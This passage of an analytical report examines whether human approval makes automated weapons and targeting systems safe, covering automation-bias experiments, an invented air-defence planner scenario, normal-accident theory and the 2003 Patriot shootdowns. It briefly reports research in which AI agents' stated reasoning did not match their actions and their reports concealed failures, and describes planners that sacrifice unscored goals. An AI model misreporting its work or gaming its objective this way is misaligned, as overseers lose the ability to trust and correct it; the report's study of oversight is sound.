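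In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, and whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. The participant could then keep or change the first answer.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer in 23% of the roughly 80,000 rounds with advice. This figure doesn't measure how often they missed errors, because it includes any change, whether the advice was right or wrong, and participants who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change. In the practice rounds, participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, in a task where guessing gives 50%. People who can barely do a task are often right to take advice, so a change of answer was not necessarily a sign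 of bias.

In the experiment, the description of the AI's testing had little effect on people's willingness to defer to it. Participants were less than two percentage points more likely to change their answer when the algorithm was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in training. An operator who reads in a manual that a recogniser is immature may not become much more cautious.

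Knowledge of AI had a larger effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined familiarity with AI, experience of it and factual knowledge about it into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for those with some background, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make a crew more deferential. But the experiment compared people who already differed in background, and who may have differed in other ways too. It didn't test a course.

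### What makes the miss rate rise or fall

Time pressure and difficulty both increase reliance on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Difficulty is probably not the only cause, because the harder rounds always came after the easier ones, when participants may have been tired or more used to the AI.

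Automation does not necessarily relieve an overloaded operator. The students in Skitka's study found the work just as hard with the aid as without it, and they tracked the moving target no better. They also made more mistakes on the events that the aid missed.

A real attack can leave much less time than these experiments did. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, argue that operators should weigh the options when there is time, but that decisions may need to become more automated when there is very little. They base this on analysis, not measurements of crews. More automation may be the only workable defence against a fast missile, but it removes the human check when time is very short, so a safety case for those engagements can't rely on the operator.

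Errors are probably also harder to catch when they are rare. In Skitka's experiment the aid failed 12 times in about an hour, so the students had repeated chances to see that it was unreliable. An operator watching a more accurate recogniser may go weeks without seeing a wrong label before a consequential one appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and concludes that people lose the ability to oversee systems that seldom need intervention. It traces the idea to Bainbridge (1983), who called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over as systems become more capable.

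If the effect is strong, making the machine more reliable brings less benefit than expected. In the invented example, suppose better software cut the errors from 100 to 50 but the operator's miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%. There would still be five wrong attacks. Skitka's experiment can't show how large the effect is, because every student with an aid faced the same number of failures.

Approving many requests in a row may have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who stop paying close attention when they have to approve one action after another. They offer no measurements of their own, and most of their examples come from office and software work. A targeting headquarters that processes a long list of recommendations has a similar routine, but a battery crew that approves two launches a month does not.

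Experience only partly helps people catch a machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong computer recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the recommendations. By contrast, Mosier's research group has reported that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. One possible explanation is that experienced people know the task better but have also seen the machine be right many more times.

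People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, according to Mitchell and colleagues. An approval screen usually shows the operator the label "missile" first, and the operator then has to find a reason to disagree. A designer could instead ask the operator to identify the track from the radar data and the day's flight plan before the label appears.

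Having operators decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces its influence, but it takes time and can lead them to neglect good advice. In laboratory experiments in 1999, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who had already committed to an answer tended to under-use an aid that could have improved it. The procedure would suit a planned strike better than defence against a missile that arrives in twenty seconds.

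### Do training, displays and explanations help?

Skitka tested several common remedies in a second simulator experiment, with 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs. All had the imperfect aid, and some in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from it. In training, some students were told they could check the aid against the gauges, and others were told they had to. A third group was told they had to check it and also learned how automation bias causes mistakes.

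The lesson on automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, or from 64% to 43%, but it did not help them catch events that the aid failed to report. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt had a significant effect. These results are discouraging for programmes that rely on a warning in the manual, but they support teaching crews about the bias itself, because the main danger for an operator who approves a machine's recommendations is following a wrong one.

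Adding a second person made no significant difference either. On average, crews missed 31% of the events that the aid didn't report. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and an improvement of that size should have been clear in the results. But Skitka's co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second operator whose only task was to check the target from different data might do better. Without a separate task and separate data for the second operator, a two-person rule can't count as two independent safeguards.

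Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to reduce errors by imposing accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, whom they tested in simulated flights with automation failures. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may simply both feel accountable and check more.

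Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. So if an operator says after an incident or exercise that the transponder display agreed with the label, a programme should not take that as proof that the operator looked at the display. Recordings of the display or of the operator's eye movements would be better evidence.

Display design looks promising, but the evidence is indirect. Skitka's students made sensible choices about the failing engine when both sources were equally prominent and came with stated reliabilities. An equivalent screen for the battery would show the recogniser's label, the transponder reply and the flight plan side by side, and clearly mark any disagreement. Yang and Park's estimates also suggest that layout matters, since dependence between two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when operators performed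 them in different areas of the interface. The estimates come from so few pairs of actions that they are only a reason to test the idea.

Explanations have the weakest support. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) considers visual displays of an AI system's reasoning worthwhile, but warns that they complicate the interface and can compromise human control. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users judged an AI answer accurate because it was fluently written or merely included references. They also describe experienced programmers who treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

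An explanation helps when the operator can check it against other information. If the recogniser's explanation for the label "missile" is the target's speed, an operator who knows that a fast friendly jet is due back can see at once that the label may be wrong. An operator with no other information learns only that the label is consistent with the machine's own reasoning. The explanation may then make the operator depend on the machine more, because it makes a wrong label more convincing.

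Training also has to change when the machine does. Puscas notes that operators need an accurate mental model of a system to know when to trust it, and that this is harder if the system continues to learn. A crew that had learned that the recogniser confuses jets with missiles in heavy rain would be watching for the wrong error if an update fixed that fault and introduced another.

### Rejecting correct advice

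An operator can also reject a correct recommendation. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the general tendency to prefer one's own judgment to that of a better machine. In air defence, this mistake can let a missile through and kill people.

The invented targeting system made 9,900 correct recommendations along with its 100 wrong ones. An operator who catches 95 of the errors but also refuses 2% of the correct recommendations makes 198 mistaken refusals, or about two for every error caught. This may be an excellent trade when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, since the crew can check again, but it could be a terrible one for a battery defending a city.

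The miss rate is an incomplete measure of an operator, because someone who rejects every recommendation misses no errors. General warnings to be suspicious are likely to reduce both missed errors and correct approvals, whereas better independent information can reduce both missed errors and wrong rejections. If an evaluation reports only how many planted errors a crew caught, readers can't tell whether the crew judged recommendations more accurately or just rejected more of them.

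Lack of knowledge about AI and visible failures both seem to encourage aversion. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people who knew least about AI were slightly less willing to take its advice than people with a moderate background. They also cite earlier research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. A crew might therefore rely on the recogniser too much for months, then too little in the week after an accident.

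A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually did better than the person alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. Giving people an explanation of the AI's output made no clear difference.

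This supports the earlier argument that keeping a human for safety is hard to justify if the weapon works better without one, but it doesn't settle whether any particular weapon should have one. An average over many tasks treats mistakes more or less alike, and an operator who approves engagements could lower a battery's overall accuracy while preventing the few errors that kill friendly pilots. A programme could knowingly accept that trade-off if it had measured both the overall error rate and the rate of those fatal errors.

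### How far the results carry over to weapons crews

Horowitz and Kahn defend using public samples, arguing that relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice and that there is no reason to expect them to judge differently from the public. This is plausible for broad tendencies, such as relying on advice more when a task is hard, but much less so for the rates themselves. A crew that identified aircraft correctly only 53% of the time would not finish its training.

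Yang and Park analysed the students' errors because professional operators rarely made any on such a simplified simulator. Skitka's students had only two five-minute practice sessions before they started, so professionals might well have noticed more of the events that the aid missed.

Professional skill doesn't remove automation bias. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA experiment found it in two-person crews of pilots, and radiologists also follow wrong recommendations. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Their cases include US Army and Navy air defence. The crews involved in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns were also trained.

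The conditions of war could also make real crews worse than the students at catching errors. Laboratory volunteers work for an hour, aren't afraid, and know that the researchers are interested in mistakes. A crew may be on its third night with little sleep, have already seen hundreds of correct labels, and have people to protect if the next label is also correct. These experiments did not measure the combined effect of such conditions.

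A weapon's fault tree should therefore not use 41% or 65% as the operator's miss rate, but a 5% rate justified by the crew's training has even less support. A programme has to measure its own crew, on its own displays, by planting errors among correct recommendations and counting both the errors the crew approves and the correct recommendations it refuses. Showing that the crew misses fewer than one error in a thousand will take a very large number of trials.

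## Why might an operator be unable to foresee what an approved decision leads to?

An operator can check whether a radar track is a friendly jet because the answer already exists when the request for approval arrives. But whether moving a radar this morning will endanger an airliner this evening depends on events that haven't happened yet, including later decisions by the software and the operator. An operator can therefore check every recommendation correctly and still approve a sequence that ends in a mishap. If nothing the operator sees distinguishes harmful approvals from harmless ones, the power to veto doesn't make the approved actions safer.

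### Checking an output and foreseeing a consequence

To foresee what a plan will lead to, an operator has to predict what the software, other systems, the enemy and the surroundings will do once it goes ahead. None of this has happened yet, so the operator can't compare it with the facts, as they can when checking what the software reports about the present. If the software reports a launcher, for example, a second sensor or a clearer photograph can help the operator find out whether the report is correct.

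Operators can catch some software errors before approving a strike but not others, as two scenarios from Breaking Defense show. In one, software mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. An operator with a good camera and enough time could catch that. In the other, a coding error makes the software confuse inert training ammunition with live rounds, and the operator finds out only after giving the order to fire. Checking the target more carefully wouldn't help, because it may be exactly what the screen shows.

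The experiments on automation bias tested only how people check a system's output, and every question had a right answer. An operator who must foresee a plan's consequences has a harder job, because no gauge shows what they will be.

Operators have trouble foreseeing what a decision leads to when the chain of events is long or includes unfamiliar steps. By contrast, anyone approving an attack on a fuel depot beside a hospital can see that the fire might spread, because that is only one step away and fires are familiar.

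The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that automation takes away the operator's understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions and what many of its operations are for. He was thinking of draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought this loss of understanding mattered most for consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game", which people need to foresee while they can still prevent them.

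### Three reasonable approvals

Suppose an AI planner manages the radars, fighter patrols and missile batteries that defend a city. It learned from simulated raids, and a commander must approve each change it recommends.

- **09:00.** The planner recommends moving a mobile radar 40 kilometres east, where hills have been hiding low-flying drones. The commander sees the gap on the map and approves. The radar was also one of two covering a civil air route.
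- **13:00.** The planner recommends sending a fighter patrol south to protect a convoy. The convoy is exposed, so the commander approves. The patrol was also the only one close enough to inspect an unknown aircraft on the air route.
- **19:00.** An airliner with a faulty transponder leaves its planned route to avoid a thunderstorm. The planner flags it as unidentified and recommends the usual response, which is to assign a battery that will fire if the aircraft comes within 30 kilometres of the city without identifying itself. The commander approves, and the detour takes the airliner inside that distance.

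Every output in this sequence was correct. The drones had a gap to fly through, the convoy needed protection, and the airliner was unidentified. The outputs were dangerous in combination because the first two approvals removed the means of identifying the airliner.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second radar would identify 90% of stray airliners, and the patrol would identify 90% of those the radar missed. With both in place, 1% remain unidentified. Removing either one raises this to 10%, and removing both raises it to 100%. A commander who compared each move separately with the arrangement at dawn would see a tenfold increase each time, but not the hundredfold increase that the two moves cause together. Comparing the second move with the arrangement at noon would reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to ask about stray airliners.

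The example is easy to follow because it includes only the events that mattered. At nine in the morning, the same radar move could have led to many other outcomes, most of them harmless. A staff officer responsible for civil air traffic might well have objected, knowing something that the approval screen did not show.

The commander could also have refused the last request, but the earlier approvals had made that decision harder too. The commander had not foreseen in the morning that, with the second radar and the patrol gone, there would be no independent source for checking the system's output in the evening.

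### Too many branches to review

A plan that responds to events is a tree of possible futures. At each step, something outside the planner's control happens, and the next action depends on it. If a plan has ten steps, and the enemy, the weather or another unit can respond to each in three ways, the number of branches is:

3¹⁰ = 59,049

At one branch per second, an operator would need more than 16 hours to review every branch. With twenty steps, there would be about 3.5 billion branches, and the review would take about 110 years.

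Nobody reviews a plan by working through every possible response. Wiener pointed out that expert chess players don't do this either, and rely on incomplete judgments about which positions are good. A commander can similarly look at only the most likely branch. But if the most likely response at each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening, all ten will happen together only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the course the commander studied probably won't occur.

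The harm may also come from a sequence of events that seems too unlikely to consider. The airliner was in danger only because a storm, a faulty transponder and two earlier moves coincided.

A computer could search the branches in seconds, which would help if it showed the commander the dangerous ones. It would need a realistic model of the enemy, and someone would have to specify in advance what counts as harm. If that specification leaves out airliners, the program will not flag a plan that endangers them.

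Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps by using other software. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so they can't list every sequence of actions in advance. Mistakes can also spread from one step to the next. Mitchell and colleagues note that users are still expected to foresee the possible consequences of each step they approve, while trying to get their own work done.

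A military planning agent works through conditional steps, as an office agent does, but its results are harder to undo. An office user can often restore a deleted file.

### The system affects what the operator sees

Few people in a modern battle see the enemy directly. According to Breaking Defense, radar, sonar, satellites and drones feed computers that combine the data into one picture. This adds to the dependence discussed in the previous section.

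A planner can have a greater effect on what the commander sees because it also moves the sensors. In the example, the aircraft was labeled "unidentified" because of the planner's earlier recommendations. The commander saw an accurate report of a situation that the planner had helped to create, and there was no reason for the screen to show that a different sensor arrangement would have identified the aircraft.

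Software that only selects information for a headquarters can also make the consequences of a decision hard to foresee. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) anticipated that decision aids might eventually pre-screen targets in ways that shape what decision makers perceive. If the software shows the commander 20 of 500 possible targets, the commander can examine those 20 carefully and still know nothing about what the other 480 would have revealed.

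An account of the system's reasoning may not help an operator foresee what a decision will lead to. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and their reports concealed failures. Some agents also divide the work among a planner, an executor and an evaluator, and exchanges between these parts can obscure important information before any person sees the result. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider a human in the loop meaningful only if that person can independently see what happens within the loop.

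### Other machines and an adapting enemy

Even if operators understood their own planner completely, it would encounter other systems that they don't understand. Paul Scharre's 2016 study for CNAS uses the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a warning, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated order completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it.

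That explanation is disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and other researchers found several contributing causes. But the analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Each firm could have tested its own program thoroughly without learning how the programs would behave together, because competitors don't share their algorithms.

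Armed forces have even less reason to share theirs. Stock exchanges can also suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that nobody can call a time-out in war.

An enemy will look for weaknesses in the planner too. If it learns that the planner always moves a radar towards low-flying drones, it can send cheap drones to draw the radar away. The commander would see a sensible response to a real threat. To foresee the result, the commander would have to work out what the enemy had learned about the planner.

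Operators want to know what their system will do, but UNIDIR observes that a commander presumably wouldn't want a system so predictable that the enemy could counter it. A commander may also value radio silence before a surprise attack more than the ability to monitor the system and stop it. Such choices can make military sense but leave the operator with less information.

### Speed and delay

Wiener compared people who are too slow to control a machine to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. A person may eventually understand a machine's behaviour, but that understanding cannot prevent harm if it takes longer than the machine takes to act.

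Speed increases the need for foresight. When steps follow one another in seconds, a commander cannot approve one, watch what happens and change course, so everything has to be right at the moment of approval. Participants in an expert roundtable held by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) concluded that if people have little time to take part in wartime decisions, they need to be able to predict the system's behaviour to a degree "well beyond current capabilities".

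Slow systems can cause the same problem if the warning comes even more slowly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The commander in the example had ten hours between the first approval and the last, which was plenty of time to move the radar back, but no sign of danger appeared until the airliner left its route.

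### Goals that leave something out

An automated planner optimizes the measure of success its designers gave it, and that measure may omit something the commander cares about. Wiener expected learning machines to train for nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars. He warned that if the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival.

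UNIDIR cites a milder example from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase to clean faster. The robot's objective doesn't include protecting the vase, and listing everything it must not disturb would be impractical. The city's planner has the same problem if its designers scored it only on drones intercepted and convoys protected. Keeping two radars on the civil air route would earn no points, so the planner would give up that coverage for even a small gain elsewhere.

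An omitted goal can also make the operator's check misleading. Suppose the screen ranks plans by expected score. The top plans may rank highly partly because they sacrifice something the score leaves out, such as the safety of airliners. A commander who approves high-scoring plans and questions low-scoring ones would then let through more of the dangerous plans than someone choosing at random.

### What a veto achieves without information

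The value of a veto depends on how differently the operator treats harmful and harmless actions. Let p be the share of proposed actions that would lead to harm, h the chance that the operator vetoes a harmful one, and s the chance that the operator vetoes a harmless one. Then:

harmful share of approved actions = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

Now suppose that harmful and harmless actions produce the same displays equally often, and that nothing else the operator knows helps to tell them apart. However the operator chooses what to veto, they will then veto both kinds at the same rate, so h equals s. The terms (1 − h) and (1 − s) cancel, and the harmful share of approved actions is p, the same as before the operator looked.

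The table applies the formula to 10,000 proposed actions, of which 100 would lead to harm. All the veto rates are invented.

| Operator | Harmful actions vetoed | Harmless actions vetoed | Harmful actions approved | Harmful share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 1.00% |
| Has no information | 10% | 10% | 90 | 1.00% |
| Has a weak clue | 15% | 10% | 85 | 0.94% |
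| Has good information | 50% | 5% | 50 | 0.53% |
| Has a misleading clue | 5% | 10% | 95 | 1.05% |

The operator without information prevents ten harmful actions, but only by also stopping 990 harmless ones. Switching the system off for a tenth of the day would have about the same effect.

An operator who spends an hour on each decision, or who fully understands automation bias, still has h equal to s unless the extra time or training brings in new information. The previous section's remedies, such as deciding before seeing the label, help people use available information but can't supply information about the future that nobody has collected.

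Wiener compared the operator's problem to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand, because the body gives no reliable sense of its own position. Similarly, the power to stop a machine doesn't prevent a disaster if the operator lacks the information to decide when to use it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from control theory in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They argue that control needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a veto supplies only the last of these. They also argue that control requires enough different responses to handle whatever disturbs the plan, but an approval screen often offers only yes or no. The commander's best answer at nine o'clock might have been "yes, but bring the radar back before the patrol leaves", which a yes-or-no screen doesn't allow.

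The assumption that operators have no information is strict, since real operators usually know something. They may recognise a reckless plan, remember that a similar one went wrong, or notice that a recommendation involves an unusually large force. Vetoes may therefore still be useful in practice, but a programme that claims approval improves safety has to identify the information that separates harmful actions from harmless ones and show that operators use it.

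Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 shows how valuable outside information can be. A Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre presents this as a success for a human in the loop, and it was. But Petrov was checking an output against his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which didn't come from the warning system. He didn't have to predict where a long series of approvals would lead.

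### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why operators of complicated equipment sometimes cannot see what is happening to it. He identified two properties that make serious accidents unavoidable in the long run. One is complexity, which lets parts interact in ways nobody expects. The other is tight coupling, which leaves no slack between parts, so trouble in one immediately affects the next.

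Scharre retells Perrow's main case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened as intended but got stuck, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

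The operators had the authority and equipment to intervene, and they did. Some of their actions turned out to be wrong because their information was incomplete or false. Perrow commented that "sometimes we must believe before we can see", meaning that people may disregard a correct reading if it doesn't fit their idea of how the plant works.

The sequence of approvals in the city's air defence had both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling. The radar and the patrol seemed to have separate purposes, but both also helped to identify strays, and this hidden connection made the system complex. Coupling was loose for most of the day but became tight in the evening, when the label, the firing rule and the airliner's speed left little time for questions.

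UNIDIR applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in 2016. Diplomats had discussed the human in the loop as a form of redundancy, a backup that compensates when another part fails. UNIDIR replied that backups can themselves cause accidents, because they add connections, make the system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. It concluded that human-machine teams would probably not be enough on their own to prevent lethal accidents.

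Its account of surprises in automated systems lists three conditions that make them more likely:

- The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person.
- The user has an incomplete idea of how the machine behaves in different situations.
- The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Requiring approval for every action removes the first condition but leaves the other two unchanged, and those two determine whether an operator can foresee consequences.

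Some researchers are more optimistic. Supporters of high reliability theory argue that well-organised institutions can run hazardous technology extremely safely. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where staff constantly look for small failures and practise their responses. UNIDIR doubts that the same culture would work for weapons that operate largely without human supervision and whose internal processes people can barely observe. It also notes that a military force has aims that compete with safety.

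Perrow's normal accident theory gives no way to calculate whether an accident that is "inevitable over a long enough period" will happen once a year or once in ten thousand years. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and air travel have become much safer even though their systems are complex. The theory explains why operators may not see trouble coming. For assurance, it is a reason to distrust claims of zero risk, but it can't show that a particular weapon is too dangerous to use.

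### Limiting the damage

Scharre argues that a human who can't foresee a failure can still be useful. He divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict its behaviour and the ability to correct it, so someone who fails to predict the first mistake may still prevent later ones.

He measures the stakes by damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long correction takes. If a fault would make a battery fire at 20 friendly aircraft and the crew recognises the problem after two, the crew has prevented 18 losses. An approval step makes it easier to intervene in time, because the system has to pause before each shot.

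The calculation of harmful shares leaves out this benefit because it treats each decision separately. The first mishap gives the operator new information, and h can rise above s from then on.

The benefit depends on the harm occurring as a series of mishaps. The operator must also see the first one, connect it with the system and still be able to stop the next. A fault that makes a recogniser mislabel jets may meet these conditions, but the chain of events that led to the airliner's loss does not, because the first visible harm is the death of everyone on board. Tracing those deaths back to a radar move ten hours earlier would also be difficult, so the same planner might create a similar combination somewhere else. Scharre himself assumes that the operator has enough information to make an informed decision and isn't giving "merely pro forma approval".

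Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) describes keeping humans in the loop as "of little and declining benefit" for new military technologies. Danzig expects complex, opaque and interacting technologies to cause accidents and other unplanned effects, and says nobody can reliably estimate the risks. He told Breaking Defense that designers should recognise from the start that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think".

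Danzig and Scharre are partly answering different questions. Scharre compares a weapon that needs approval with a similar one that doesn't, and he is right that the pause can prevent repeated mistakes. Danzig asks whether approval can keep a whole collection of new technologies under control. A "declining" contribution from operators is plausible as systems plan further ahead and supply more of the operator's information, but this is a forecast about technology in general, and a programme can't use it to judge how much its own operators contribute.

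### Don't commanders already approve what they can't foresee?

Commanders have always approved actions without knowing exactly what would follow. An artillery officer can't predict exactly where the next shell will land, and a general who orders a captain to take a hill doesn't know which path the captain will choose. Armies accept this uncertainty, so it may seem unreasonable to demand perfect foresight from the operator of a planner.

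The reply is right that perfect foresight is too high a standard, but the artillery officer has useful knowledge without being able to predict where a single shell will land. Years of firing have shown how widely shells scatter. Suppose practically all of them land within 200 metres of the aim point. The officer can then approve a target one kilometre from a village and refuse one 100 metres away. Distance from the village therefore gives the officer information about downstream harm, so h is much higher than s.

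A shell also has limited effects. It can't fly farther than the gun's range, it explodes once, and it doesn't move a radar on the way. An officer who knows the pattern of failure and the limits of the effects doesn't need to foresee each case.

Some intelligent weapons are much like a shell. A homing munition with one small warhead, released over an empty stretch of sea to look for warships, can make only one mistake, and there is little nearby for it to hit. Its operator can make a sensible decision without understanding how it recognises targets. Limits on area, time and target work partly by making a weapon more like a shell.

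Subordinates are a harder comparison, because a captain can act in many ways and may surprise the general. The general relies on their similar training and may have watched the captain's decisions for years. The captain also understands aims that the order didn't mention, such as not shelling the village on the way up. As Scharre notes, people can ignore an order that makes no sense, such as one with target coordinates that turn out to be their own base. A captain can also call back and ask.

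People also tend to make different mistakes, whereas a software flaw repeats in every copy. Suppose each of 100 captains has an independent 1% chance of making a particular error today. The expected number of errors is one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If 100 copies of a planner instead face the same conditions and share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing today, the expected number of errors is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. A commander who is used to losing one unit to a bad decision may not be prepared for so many failing at once.

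Human subordinates are risky too, because they panic, disobey and sometimes commit atrocities. Wiener saw a contradiction in wanting a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, and he thought machines would present the same problem as they improved. Chin and colleagues likewise treat control as depending on aligned goals between the levels of an organisation, whether the lower level consists of people or machines.

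Leaders can also approve plans made entirely by people and then lose control of them. Danzig cites the German mobilisation of 1914, according to Breaking Defense. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Although he had the highest authority in the country, he had no practical alternative to approve. The precedent shows that armies have long used plans with unforeseeable consequences, but it hardly shows that a leader's approval made those plans safe.

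A planner with wide authority lacks most of the properties that make artillery and subordinates acceptable. How it fails may be unknown, and its failures can be unlike human ones. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that image classifiers identified patterns resembling static as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence, a mistake no one would expect from experience with people. The planner's effects may also reach every radar, patrol and battery it can direct, and a software change can make its past record less relevant.

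These difficulties are not permanent. If a planner had a long record in similar conditions without software changes, a commander could know how it tends to fail, much as an artillery officer knows how shells scatter. If it could move only one radar within a small area, its effects would also be limited. The commander could then reasonably approve plans without tracing their consequences, but most of the assurance would come from the planner's record and limits rather than from reviewing the plan.

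## What happened when people supervised automated weapons and targeting systems?

In 2003, US crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Both times the system had wrongly reported an enemy missile, and a person could have held fire. In 1988, the crew of a US warship misread largely correct data and shot down an airliner. In 1983, a Soviet officer rightly refused to believe a warning of nuclear attack. The most recent cases, from Gaza and Iran, involve software that helps headquarters staff choose targets, and much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

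### Patriot's two operating modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where a screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop and can only stop an engagement.

John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use the automatic mode.

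Ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to direct each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and in Hawley's view the Army came home complacent. By 2003, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

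### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The battery's crew had little information beyond what was on the screen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification modes that could have shown an aircraft was friendly. The other mode was working at the battery, but the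 Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

Patriot's software used the absence of a transponder reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile. The crew then checked the classification by querying for the same reply, so their check was not independent. One dead transponder misled both the software and the crew.

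The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two may have been timing from different moments. Either way, the crew would have done best to wait, since the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly and engage early.

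The crew had the authority and a working means to hold fire, but they could not tell how weak the basis for the symbol was. The criteria for displaying it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

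The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes, the Tornado's transponder and the route planners had given it. US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that Central Command's investigators decided the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules. This accident therefore doesn't fit the usual picture of an operator departing from procedure, because the crew followed the procedure and it didn't catch the error.

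### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher back to ready.

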